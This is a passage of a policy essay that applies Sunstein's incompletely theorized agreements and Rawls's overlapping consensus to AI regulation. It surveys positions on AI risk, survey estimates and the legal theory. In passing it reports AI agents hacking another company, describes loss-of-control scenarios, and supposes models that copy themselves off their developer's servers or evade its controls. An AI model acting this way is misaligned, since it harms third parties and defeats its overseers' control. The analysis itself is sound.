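# Incompletely theorized agreements and overlapping consensus as a basis for AI policy

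## The policies at issue and the disagreement over AI risk

Political theory has two well-known accounts of how people who disagree about fundamentals often manage to agree on a rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "incompletely theorized agreement" to mean agreement on an outcome or a low-level rule among people who disagree on the deeper theory that justifies it. The philosopher John Rawls uses "overlapping consensus" to mean support for one political conception from several moral or religious doctrines, each on its own moral grounds. Both accounts deal with disputes about values, but the dispute over AI policy is largely a factual one about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and how likely they are to do enormous damage.

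In November 2025, two groups with very different expectations of AI published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of explosive progress. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which likens AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects arrived gradually. The essay does not resolve their differences. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their respective median dates for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Yet both groups want developers to be required to disclose their safety measures, and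 both want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The essay grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

### Four policies

Transparency requirements oblige frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to publish information about their models and how they manage the dangers. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* centres on two documents, a Secure Development Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and limits severe risks, and a system card, which describes a particular model and its tests. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean W. Ball took different views of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed,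 but then wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's more detailed *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) together. They asked developers to disclose when a model first reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train it to follow, publish their reasons for thinking it will not cause a catastrophe, and protect employees who report extreme risks. Much of the appeal is that no regulator would have to approve any of this. Ball and Kokotajlo say transparency has less of a downside than other regulation, and Anthropic argues that, while views on catastrophic risk differ, disclosure gives policymakers the evidence they need to decide whether to go further.

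Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong with a model, for instance when it has caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer set. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts that a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026, which is an obvious candidate for such a report. Incident reports record what happened, including things that nobody planned for, whereas transparency documents mostly record what a company plans and believes. Kapoor and colleagues also want information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly. Because incident reporting produces evidence only after an event, someone who expects smaller failures before larger ones has more reason to value it than someone who fears a first failure that nobody survives.

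Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before its public release, for example for its ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer's own staff, outside auditors or a government body can do this. Kapoor and colleagues ask for independent evaluation both during and at the end of training, and they think governments have a role in evaluating models that bear on national security. The term "pre-deployment testing" doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. The developer might only have to publish the result, or a government might have the power to stop the release, and many people could support required publication but oppose giving a government that power. A good result also leaves much uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues all expect AI systems to remain misaligned (that is, to behave in ways that depart from what people want), often in ways that evaluations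 miss.

Public research funding is government money for work on making AI systems safer and understanding what they do. Kapoor and colleagues name several lines of research that deserve investment, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations go on inside a neural network, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. They want governments to build their own technical expertise, but they do not specify that the state should pay for this research, so people could agree that it deserves investment without agreeing on a public budget for it. Those who support public funding could still disagree about what to fund, since someone worried about discrimination would write a different call for proposals from someone worried about extinction.

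### The positions and their best cases

The most alarmed participants fear a loss of control, in which AI systems act on goals their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the most likely outcome is the death of everyone on the planet. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarizes the book's argument. In this argument, developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so engineers cannot inspect the plan inside. The goals specified in training may no longer matter once a system can rewrite itself, and nothing caps AI ability at the human level. David Krueger,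 who runs the nonprofit Evitable, also says in the L.A. Times article that people are already delegating decisions to AI, and power along with them. If the argument holds, waiting for proof is a mistake, because proof might come only with the catastrophe.

Some people in this camp are less certain than Soares. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The four policies are a small part of what some of these people want. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries which break limits on computing power should have their data centres destroyed from the air.

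Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the Scripps News article that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Her objection supports the case for putting present harms first. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination, privacy and labor rights among the problems that talk of extinction crowds out. Investigators can find and count the victims of these harms, and legislators can check whether a rule reduced the harm. Extinction scenarios also skip difficult steps. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, points out that making a working pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. A study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói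 félnek* (2026), found that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. This does not show that the rest dismiss it, since, as the same article notes, a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still have more immediate worries.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the gap between what AI can do and how it is used as the central fact about AI. A system can beat experts on a benchmark and still be unable to replace a software engineer, because the benchmark captures little of the job. They think strong AGI would need a feedback loop with the real world, which could run only as fast as real-world events allow. Society would therefore have time to adapt, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this, denying that advanced AI would spread slowly once it exists, that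 progress has strict speed limits, and that control would suffice without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

National-security advocates start from rivalry between states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the countries that harness AI successfully will shape the geopolitics of the century, and it also warns of cyber offense, biological misuse and autonomous systems. It sees early signs of AI accelerating its own development, which would intensify competition among companies and nations. On this view, a government can fail by falling behind an adversary or by letting its own companies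 build something dangerous without knowing what they have. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that people will not get the benefits of AI without a global security architecture that keeps competing powers reasonably stable. Testing and disclosure to the state serve either aim, but publication to the whole world, including adversaries, fits less well.

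A final group fears overregulation. Will Rinehart's *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* (2024) gives their economic argument. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that a society can benefit from delaying a decision because delay keeps options open. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck added that the society also forgoes returns while it waits. If AI would save lives, people will die because of the delay. Rinehart also argues, with the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, that a probability of doom means nothing unless somebody has defined doom. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025) argues more narrowly that lawmakers can deal with the current frontier of language models by adapting existing law, though the author acknowledges that other people use "AI" to mean something far more powerful.

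### How far apart the estimates are

A risk estimate is the probability a person gives to a stated harm from AI. The longest-running series of such estimates comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016. Portfolio reports that, for the round published in September 2026, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The responses were collected in December 2024. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round.

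More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked separately about a world where AI stays a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The table also draws on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* for the spread of the AI Impacts answers.

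| Respondents | Stated harm | Median | Spread or comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | Quartiles 1% and 25%; answers up to 100% | Portfolio; Hanania |
| Panel experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow | 1% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
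| Panel experts, mid-2026 | The same, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow | 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel experts, mid-2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% | Superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The two 10% figures match by coincidence, since disempowerment need not kill anyone and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is far from extinction. The table does show that much of the disagreement about risk comes from questions that precede whether AI is dangerous, such as how fast it will progress. The same panel's median for 2100 rises fivefold when the institute tells it to assume rapid progress, so two people who agree on how dangerous AI would be can report very different risks if they expect different rates of progress.

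These estimates are imprecise. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but admitted in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. Still, these problems do not easily explain why the researchers' answers varied so widely.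 A quarter answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

Some of the institute's forecasters gave low risk estimates because they expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Since a low risk estimate can depend on an expectation of regulation, it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to regulate.

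*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a lower bar for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In its three-round study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. They did not agree on which risks to worry about most. Weapons and cyberattacks led the list of top-three concerns with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

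Risk estimates should change with evidence, but two people who update correctly on the same evidence can end up further apart. A person's probability before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Suppose Ann gives a 20% chance, and Ben 1%, that a new model would copy itself off its developer's servers if it could. Both trust a test that correctly flags 80% of models with this fault and wrongly flags 10% of models without it, and the test flags this model. Out of 1,000 such models, Ann would expect 200 faulty ones, of which 160 are flagged, and 800 sound ones, of which 80 are flagged, so her posterior is 160 out of 240, or 67%. Ben would expect 8 flagged from 10 faulty models and 99 from 990 sound ones, so his posterior is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%. The gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to 59. If the test had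 not flagged the model, Ann's estimate would have dropped to about 5% and Ben's to 0.2%.

### Policy, reasons and facts

People can agree on a policy, on the reasons for it, or on the facts behind those reasons without agreeing on all three. In the joint essay, both groups want information about rapid gains in AI capability to flow out of the companies, because secrecy would block oversight. But they disagree on the facts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect automated AI research to set off an explosion of capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a shortage of real-world data. Both groups also support alignment research and accept that alignment is unsolved, but they differ on why the research matters. Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one useful safeguard among several, while the others think it is indispensable for strong AGI because they expect the remaining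 safeguards to fail.

Concern about AI risk does not produce agreement on policy. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers favoured more safety research, but they were split on which global pace of development would leave them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

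Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Rinehart writes that if advanced AI reduces mortality, people should be willing to bear even large existential risks. Someone who took that view could accept Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and still favor pressing ahead. No test result would change their position, because the dispute is over how much risk is worth taking. Events could, however, settle the dispute between Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor. The two groups are working together on measurements that would show in advance which of the two futures is coming.

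## Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

Sunstein developed his idea to explain how courts can work when judges disagree about liberty, equality and property. He presented it in his Tanner Lectures at Harvard, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), and in a *Harvard Law Review* article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). For Sunstein, a person needs both a general theory and a series of steps from it to a concrete conclusion to theorize a subject completely. Few people have both, but judges who lack them, or who have them and disagree, can still settle who wins a case and give a narrow explanation for the result. If they cannot agree on an abstraction, they look for agreement on something more particular.

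Part of Sunstein's argument is that people can know that slavery is wrong without knowing exactly why, just as they can know that snow melts without knowing exactly what causes it. A shared conclusion can also have several competing explanations. He describes judges who all wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Some cared about respecting precedent, some about women's equality and some about privacy. Others doubted that restrictions on abortion would protect fetuses in practice.

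### Three forms of agreement

Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized" for agreements that leave different things open. In an incompletely specified agreement, people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. They may agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Eastern Europe's post-communist constitutions included many abstract provisions of this kind, and sharp disputes over their content followed. Sunstein finds the same pattern when legislators create regulatory agencies. They agree that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable", or provide "a margin of safety", and leave people who took no part in the agreement to decide what those words require.

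People can also agree on a mid-level principle while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. Many Americans believe that the government may not discriminate by race. They may have no general theory of equality and may disagree about whether a prison can separate inmates by race when tensions are severe. Two people can agree that the government may restrict speech only if it shows a clear and present danger. One may accept this on utilitarian grounds and the other on Kantian grounds, and they may disagree about whether it allows the government to stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan.

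Sunstein is most interested in agreement on particular outcomes, together with the low-level rules or reasons that explain them. People can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles per hour makes sense, and that a particular driver broke it, without much of a theory of criminal punishment. "Low-level" is a comparative term, like "big" or "old", and he offers no procedure for deciding what qualifies. Roughly, a reason is low-level if nobody claims to derive it from one large theory of what is right or good, and if more than one such theory is compatible with it. The rule that the government may not favor one viewpoint over another is fairly low-level, much more so than the claim that free speech exists to protect a certain conception of personal autonomy.

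The forms differ in when the parties have to face their disagreement. Agreement on an outcome settles the case at hand, and the parties may never have to resolve their deeper dispute. An incompletely specified agreement postpones the dispute until someone has to apply the agreement, but it can still be worthwhile. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech is crucial to making a constitution, and that agreement on particular doctrines and practices is crucial to living under one. Rawls, by contrast, was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions.

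### Endangered species and criminal sentences

People can support protecting endangered species for very different reasons. One supporter believes people have obligations to other species or to nature itself. Another wants stable ecosystems, and a third thinks an obscure plant might yield a medicine. All three can vote for a law against killing members of any species on an official list, and a court can enforce it without deciding whose reason is best. But suppose biologists establish that a listed snail has no medical use and its ecosystem would do fine without it. Two of the three supporters would lose their reason to protect the snail, and if the law allowed exemptions, they might ask for one. A rule with no exemptions would hold the coalition together better, because nobody would have occasion to ask what the protection is for.

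The US Sentencing Commission had a harder job, because it had to assign numbers to punishments. Its seven members were writing guidelines to prevent unjustifiably wide variation in federal judges' sentences. Sunstein takes his account from Stephen Breyer, a member of the commission who later joined the Supreme Court.

Some people urged the commission to follow "just deserts", which meant ranking crimes by severity. The commissioners disagreed about the ranking, and Sunstein explains how trying to accommodate them all could have made punishments ever more severe. Each time the commission took up a new crime, some members could insist that it was worse than those already on the list. If fraud carried three years, say, they might demand four for burglary, and other members might then demand five for a fraud against pensioners. Sentences would keep rising even if no commissioner thought sentences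 in general were too short.

Others proposed deterrence, under which a sentence should prevent enough crime to justify imposing it. To apply this, the commission would have needed evidence of how much more crime a slightly longer sentence prevents, and it had none. Sunstein adds that the seven members would probably not have agreed that deterrence was the only purpose of punishment.

The commission therefore adopted no general view of what punishment is for. It based the guidelines mainly on typical or average past practice, which filtered out extreme sentences. Where it departed from past practice, it gave specific, low-level reasons. Breyer later explained that there were good arguments "all over the place pointing in opposite directions". He suggested that anyone who doubted this should rank all crimes by how much punishment they deserve, ask some friends to do the same and compare the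 lists.

The commissioners could do this only because judges had already passed many sentences. Lawmakers who regulate a new technology have no such record to average. They could borrow a starting point from an older industry, but they would have to agree on which industry is comparable. People who liken AI to electricity will not choose the same one as people who expect AI to escape human control.

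Where no suitable rule exists, judges can reason by analogy, which Sunstein treats as the other main way to resolve disputes without first principles. Suppose the courts have held that an employer may not fire someone for agreeing to serve on a jury, and a judge must now decide the case of an employee fired for refusing to commit perjury. The judge looks for a low-level principle that explains the earlier decision, for example that an employer may not require an employee to commit a crime. That principle also covers the new case, so the employee wins. Several judges could accept this reasoning even if they disagreed about how labor markets work or what employers owe their workers.

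### The case for avoiding deep theory

Sunstein gives seven arguments for such agreements, several of them about helping people live together. The most obvious is that judges have to decide cases, and a society could not be stable if every dispute reopened fundamental questions. This argument is convincing, but an agreement on an outcome can depend heavily on who is making it. In 1992 the Supreme Court declined to overrule *Roe*, and Sunstein used support for that result as an example of people reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. The Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after its membership had changed.

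He also thinks people show respect by not attacking each other's deepest convictions unnecessarily. Judges who want to reaffirm *Roe* should, if they can, avoid denying that a fetus is a human being, just as friends with opposed views on the Middle East sometimes agree not to discuss it much. Sunstein admits that open disagreement can be respectful too. He thinks it appropriate to contest a conviction that rests on a demonstrable error of fact or logic, or that denies the basic dignity of some human beings. He does not dwell on a further difficulty, which is that people who lose a case usually want to know why, and they may not feel respected if the judges avoid the question they care about most.

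Sunstein's argument about losers is the most useful one for politics. If judges do not endorse a large theory, the people who lose a case "lose a decision, but not the world". The court has not declared their convictions inadmissible, so they can obey the ruling without renouncing them, and they may win on another occasion. The argument works well for a business group or a union that expects to be in court again next year, but much less well when the decision cannot be reversed. Someone who agrees with Nate Soares that AI will most likely kill everyone would take little comfort from the chance that their views may prevail after the next model is released.

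Sunstein also argues that a theory which explains all of free speech by autonomy, or all of property by economic efficiency, will get particular cases wrong, because people value many different things in different ways. A theorist could respond by including several values in the theory. Sunstein replies that such a theory would still have to draw its support from particular cases, so judges should examine the cases closely.

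Sunstein also argues that leaving theory incomplete lets the law improve. Judges once accepted an analogy between homosexual relations and incest that many people later found bizarre. A legal system that had by then adopted a final theory of equality might have been unable to adjust. But low-level reasoning had also allowed judges to rely on the bad analogy without examining it, and Sunstein acknowledges that high-level theories played a role in the women's movement, the New Deal and other movements that changed American constitutional law. His account suggests that people outside the courts often supply the new ideas, and that judges who have not committed to an old theory are freer to adopt them.

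The remaining arguments are practical. Busy people with limited abilities may be unable to find a complete theory, and precedent lets them take earlier answers for granted and spend their time on new questions. A judge with a complete theory would probably also have to disregard many past decisions that did not fit it. These arguments are strong for a court with hundreds of cases to decide but weaker for a legislature, which can spend two years on a single bill and repeal any earlier law that conflicts with it.

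### Why judges more than legislators

Sunstein wrote his account for judges. Most of the judges he has in mind are unelected, and he thinks this is the main reason for them to be modest. They also lack the tools to carry out large reforms. A court that strikes down one rule for the sake of a grand theory may cause problems elsewhere that the judges did not foresee and cannot correct. The rule of law is also meant to stop officials from deciding cases by their own ultimate convictions, so there is a presumption against bringing those convictions into the courtroom.

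No such presumption applies to legislators. Sunstein does count some legislation as incompletely theorized agreements, such as laws on endangered species and on the right to form unions. But he says that high-level theories properly play a large part in democratic politics and that there is no taboo on appealing to them. By his standards, then, a legislator who says that a bill is necessary to prevent human extinction is doing nothing wrong, even if the speech loses the bill some votes. Avoiding deep theory may help legislators pass a law, but they have no duty to do it.

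Keeping theory out of a law can be difficult because supporters often want the law to endorse their own reasons. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that officials may bargain strategically over how much theory should accompany a decision, with some seeking a broad rationale and others a narrow one. In a statute, this bargaining may concern the opening statement of findings and purposes. Drafters can protect a mixed coalition by keeping the statement short, but judges and regulators often consult it when the rest of the text is unclear, so a short one leaves them more discretion.

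### Objections

An agreement can be easy to reach and still be bad. Sunstein gives the example of a rule forbidding anyone under twenty to work, which would be perfectly clear but neither just nor efficient. He also concedes that the Sentencing Commission may have built ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past practice. He replies that the benefits of such agreements are only partial, but that no legal system could be just, efficient or even feasible without them. This is probably true, but it only justifies having such agreements in general. It doesn't show that any particular one is good, so somebody still has to check whether the rule does what its supporters want.

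A related worry is that judges who avoid theory will treat similar cases differently. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so a judge needs some principle to decide which similarities matter. Sunstein accepts this, but says that reasoning by analogy commits judges to treating two litigants alike unless they differ in a relevant way, and that low-level principles are enough to identify such a difference. These principles produce consistency mainly within one area of law, however. He expects contract law to fit poorly with tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) and to contain inconsistent strands itself. He doubts that any system with so many officials could be fully coherent, and he regards some inconsistency as the natural result of limiting conflict.

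The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that judges can set limits on theory in advance. In his lecture *In Praise of Theory*, published in 1997, he grouped Sunstein with the judge Richard Posner as members of an anti-theoretical "Chicago School". Dworkin believed that any claim about what the law requires depends on principles, and that a judge must be ready to defend those principles if they seem to conflict with other parts of the law. The judge may then have to appeal to a more general principle, and perhaps to a still more general one, a process Dworkin called "justificatory ascent". He did not think judges should construct a complete theory before every decision. He thought most cases require no such ascent, but that a judge cannot know beforehand which ones will.

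*MacPherson v. Buick*, which Benjamin Cardozo decided for New York's highest court in 1916, illustrates the point. American courts had generally allowed people to sue a manufacturer for negligence only if they had bought the product directly from it, with an exception for inherently dangerous goods such as poison. Donald MacPherson was injured when a defective wheel collapsed on a Buick he had bought from a dealer. Cardozo asked why the exception existed, rather than only whether a car resembles poison, and concluded that it should cover any product that will foreseeably endanger people if its maker is careless. A judge who refused on principle to ask why the exception existed would have left it arbitrary.

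Sunstein responded to the lecture in *From Theory to Practice Order of the Coif Lecture* (1997), published in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, but he had already conceded a good deal in the Tanner Lectures, where he defends only a presumption in favor of low-level principles. He says judges should theorize more ambitiously when they cannot decide a case otherwise, or when the argument for a theory is so strong that judges with many different views should accept it. Sunstein could also say that Cardozo stopped well short of high theory, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that careless manufacturers should pay for foreseeable injuries.

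The remaining dispute is largely about how far to trust judges. Sunstein thinks they are likely to choose crude or mistaken theories and may fail to put even a correct one into practice. Dworkin would answer that a judge who stops theorizing early still relies on general assumptions and has merely failed to examine them. His objection has less force against legislators who want to pass a bill, because each can have their own full justification and they don't need to write a joint one. It becomes more serious when a court has to interpret the law they passed.

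### Sorting two AI clauses

A law might require frontier developers to report certain incidents to a public authority within 15 days. Its supporters would mainly be agreeing on a particular outcome and a low-level reason for it, that the authority needs the information while it can still act on it. One supporter may want early warning of a loss of control, and another may want a record of ordinary product failures. They do not have to settle which is more important to determine whether a company reported on time. The 15-day deadline can be somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, and still be acceptable to everyone.

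A clause requiring developers to "take reasonable care" to prevent serious harm is an incompletely specified agreement, like regulatory statutes that require "reasonable" measures. Someone who fears extinction may think that no reasonable company would train a model it cannot fully understand, while someone who fears overregulation may think that ordinary testing is enough. Both can vote for the clause while expecting their own reading to prevail, and a judge, jury or regulator will later have to choose between them. The phrase is less open than it looks in older fields, because courts have spent generations deciding what careful drivers and doctors do, but they have made few such decisions about frontier AI.

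Most real provisions combine precise terms with vague ones. The 15-day deadline is precise, but if the law requires reports of "serious" incidents without defining the word, its supporters have not agreed on which incidents must be reported. They will have to face that question the first time a model tries to evade its developer's controls and harms nobody.

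## Rawls's overlapping consensus and the modus vivendi

While Sunstein wanted to know how judges who disagree about fundamentals can decide the next case, Rawls wanted to know how a democracy could hold together for generations when its citizens would never agree about religion or morality. He introduced the idea of an overlapping consensus in his 1985 essay *Justice as Fairness: Political Not Metaphysical*. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he defended it against the charge that it was only a truce.

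### A society that stays divided

Rawls argues that people who are free to think and speak will go on adopting different religions and moral outlooks. He regards this disagreement as permanent, because only a government that used its power oppressively could get everyone to accept a single doctrine. He calls these doctrines "comprehensive" because they cover what is valuable in life and what sort of person to be, as well as how to organize politics. Catholicism and utilitarianism are comprehensive doctrines, and so is John Stuart Mill's liberalism, because Mill recommended individuality as a way of living, an ideal many citizens do not share.

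People could still obey the same laws out of self-interest. Thomas Hobbes, who wrote during the religious and political conflicts of seventeenth-century England, relied on the fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life to get hostile groups to obey one ruler. Rawls thinks such an arrangement lasts only as long as everyone's interests happen to favor it. He also thinks citizens of established democracies have more to build on than Hobbes's readers, because they have inherited three centuries of democratic ideas and feel some attachment to them.

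In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) explains why penalizing everyone who rejected a constitution would not solve the problem either, even if it kept the constitution stable. In a democracy, political power belongs to all citizens equally, so those who use it should be able to justify the basic rules to the people they coerce. Courts and police would still enforce the law, but the system's lasting support should come from the sense of justice citizens develop by growing up under just institutions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls had imagined a society whose members all held the same comprehensive doctrine, but he later came to think this was utopian.

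His solution is a political conception of justice, a set of principles for a society's main institutions that does not depend on any comprehensive doctrine. It starts from ideas familiar in a democracy, for example that citizens are free and equal and that society should be a fair system of cooperation between them. People can then accept the same principles for different reasons, which Rawls compares to reaching the same theorem from different premises. In his model case, some citizens support toleration and the basic liberties because their religion holds that faith must be free. Others derive the same liberties from a liberal philosophy like Kant's, based on autonomy, or Mill's, based on individuality. The rest have no overall system but care about many things, and they think that political values such as equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

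### The power-shift test

Critics might say that this is still a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each party keeps only while the balance of power and interests makes it worthwhile. Rawls's example is a treaty between two states with opposed aims. Sensible negotiators draft it so that neither state can gain by breaking it and both know this. Each state then complies out of national interest, which includes an interest in its reputation for honoring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

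An overlapping consensus has a moral object, because citizens agree on principles of justice and on what they owe each other, whereas the two states in a modus vivendi agree only on terms. It also has moral grounds, because each citizen thinks the principles are right by the standards of their own religion or philosophy, so it survives a shift in power. People who believe faith should be free would still support toleration if they became a large majority, because they never supported it out of weakness.

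Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this power-shift test. Both held that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Either side might accept toleration while it was too weak to win, but would abandon it once dominant. Rawls adds that groups with this attitude do little harm if they are small and likely to stay small, because the great majority supports toleration on principle.

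The test is hard to apply because it depends on what people would do with power they do not have. A weak group has good reason to keep its promises whether or not it believes in them, so its conduct is weak evidence of its convictions. Better evidence would be what the group teaches its members about people who disagree, or what it does where it already governs. The test also assumes that people's convictions stay the same. Someone who withdraws support after sincerely changing their mind, perhaps because of new evidence about AI, was not necessarily waiting for power, although the agreement has still lost a supporter.

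Rawls doubts that utilitarians would reliably support everyone's liberties. They want the greatest total or average welfare, and restricting some people's liberties might produce it. He hopes they can still support the liberties as a means to that welfare. Someone who judges AI laws purely by the expected number of deaths is in a similar position, since their support for any law depends on the result of a calculation.

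Young argues in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* that moral grounds do not guarantee stability. Suppose a citizen thinks toleration is right but believes even more strongly that her church's teaching on marriage is God's law. If her side gained power, she might decide that morality required her to impose that teaching on everyone. Young concludes that stability would require supporters to hold the political conception at least as firmly as anything else they believe, and notes Rawls's concession that a conflict of values could lead some of them to withdraw. This shows that moral support can fail, but not that it is as fragile as support based on self-interest, because the people Young describes have a reason to keep toleration after a victory, even if something else might outweigh it. The sixteenth-century Catholic would have had none.

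### How a truce can become a principle

A society can develop an overlapping consensus over time. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly because the alternative was endless civil war, and Rawls sketches how later generations might come to believe in it.

The process depends on most people not having a tightly organized worldview. Their political principles might follow from their religion, merely be compatible with it, or contradict it, and most have never worked out which. They can therefore come to value toleration for the good it does before they ask whether their doctrine permits it. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine rather than give up toleration. Rawls suggests that it is hard to keep believing that people are damned after long cooperating with them on fair terms.

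A constitution also helps by putting basic rights beyond ordinary bargaining, so that groups have less to fear from losing an election and less reason to keep old hostilities alive in the hope of a better opportunity. People who see others doing their part tend to do their own, and their trust grows the longer the cooperation succeeds. They also learn that a society without religious unity can be reasonably harmonious, which earlier generations had no way of knowing.

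In *Political Liberalism* (2005, first published in 1993), Rawls adds a stage between a modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus. In this "constitutional consensus", citizens accept certain liberties and electoral procedures as a matter of principle, but they share no deeper idea of society and still disagree about how far many rights extend. Democratic politics then deepens and widens the agreement. Parties have to win votes outside their own group, so they learn to argue in terms that others can accept.

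Catholicism provides some evidence for this account. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that people have a right to religious freedom. In a 1998 letter to his editor, Rawls counted Catholicism since the council among the religions that can support a constitutional democracy. But the change took more than four centuries from the start of the Reformation, and it is hard to know how much of it came from long cooperation.

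The process can also fail, since a coalition of interests does not become principled simply by lasting. Cohen, in *Reflections on Democracy's Fragility*, recounts Rawls's view that German parties under the Kaiser and in the Weimar Republic acted like pressure groups, seeking benefits for their own supporters and not making the broader arguments about justice that might have taught citizens to value democracy for itself. Cohen allows that class conflict and anti-democratic traditions may also have contributed. He also cites Rawls's doubt that a full overlapping consensus is possible if political and economic interests conflict deeply and no constitution can overcome this.

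Even if the process works, it takes generations. If Daniel Kokotajlo is right to expect strong AGI within a few years, a coalition that forms now to regulate AI will have very little time to develop this kind of allegiance.

### Agreement about evidence

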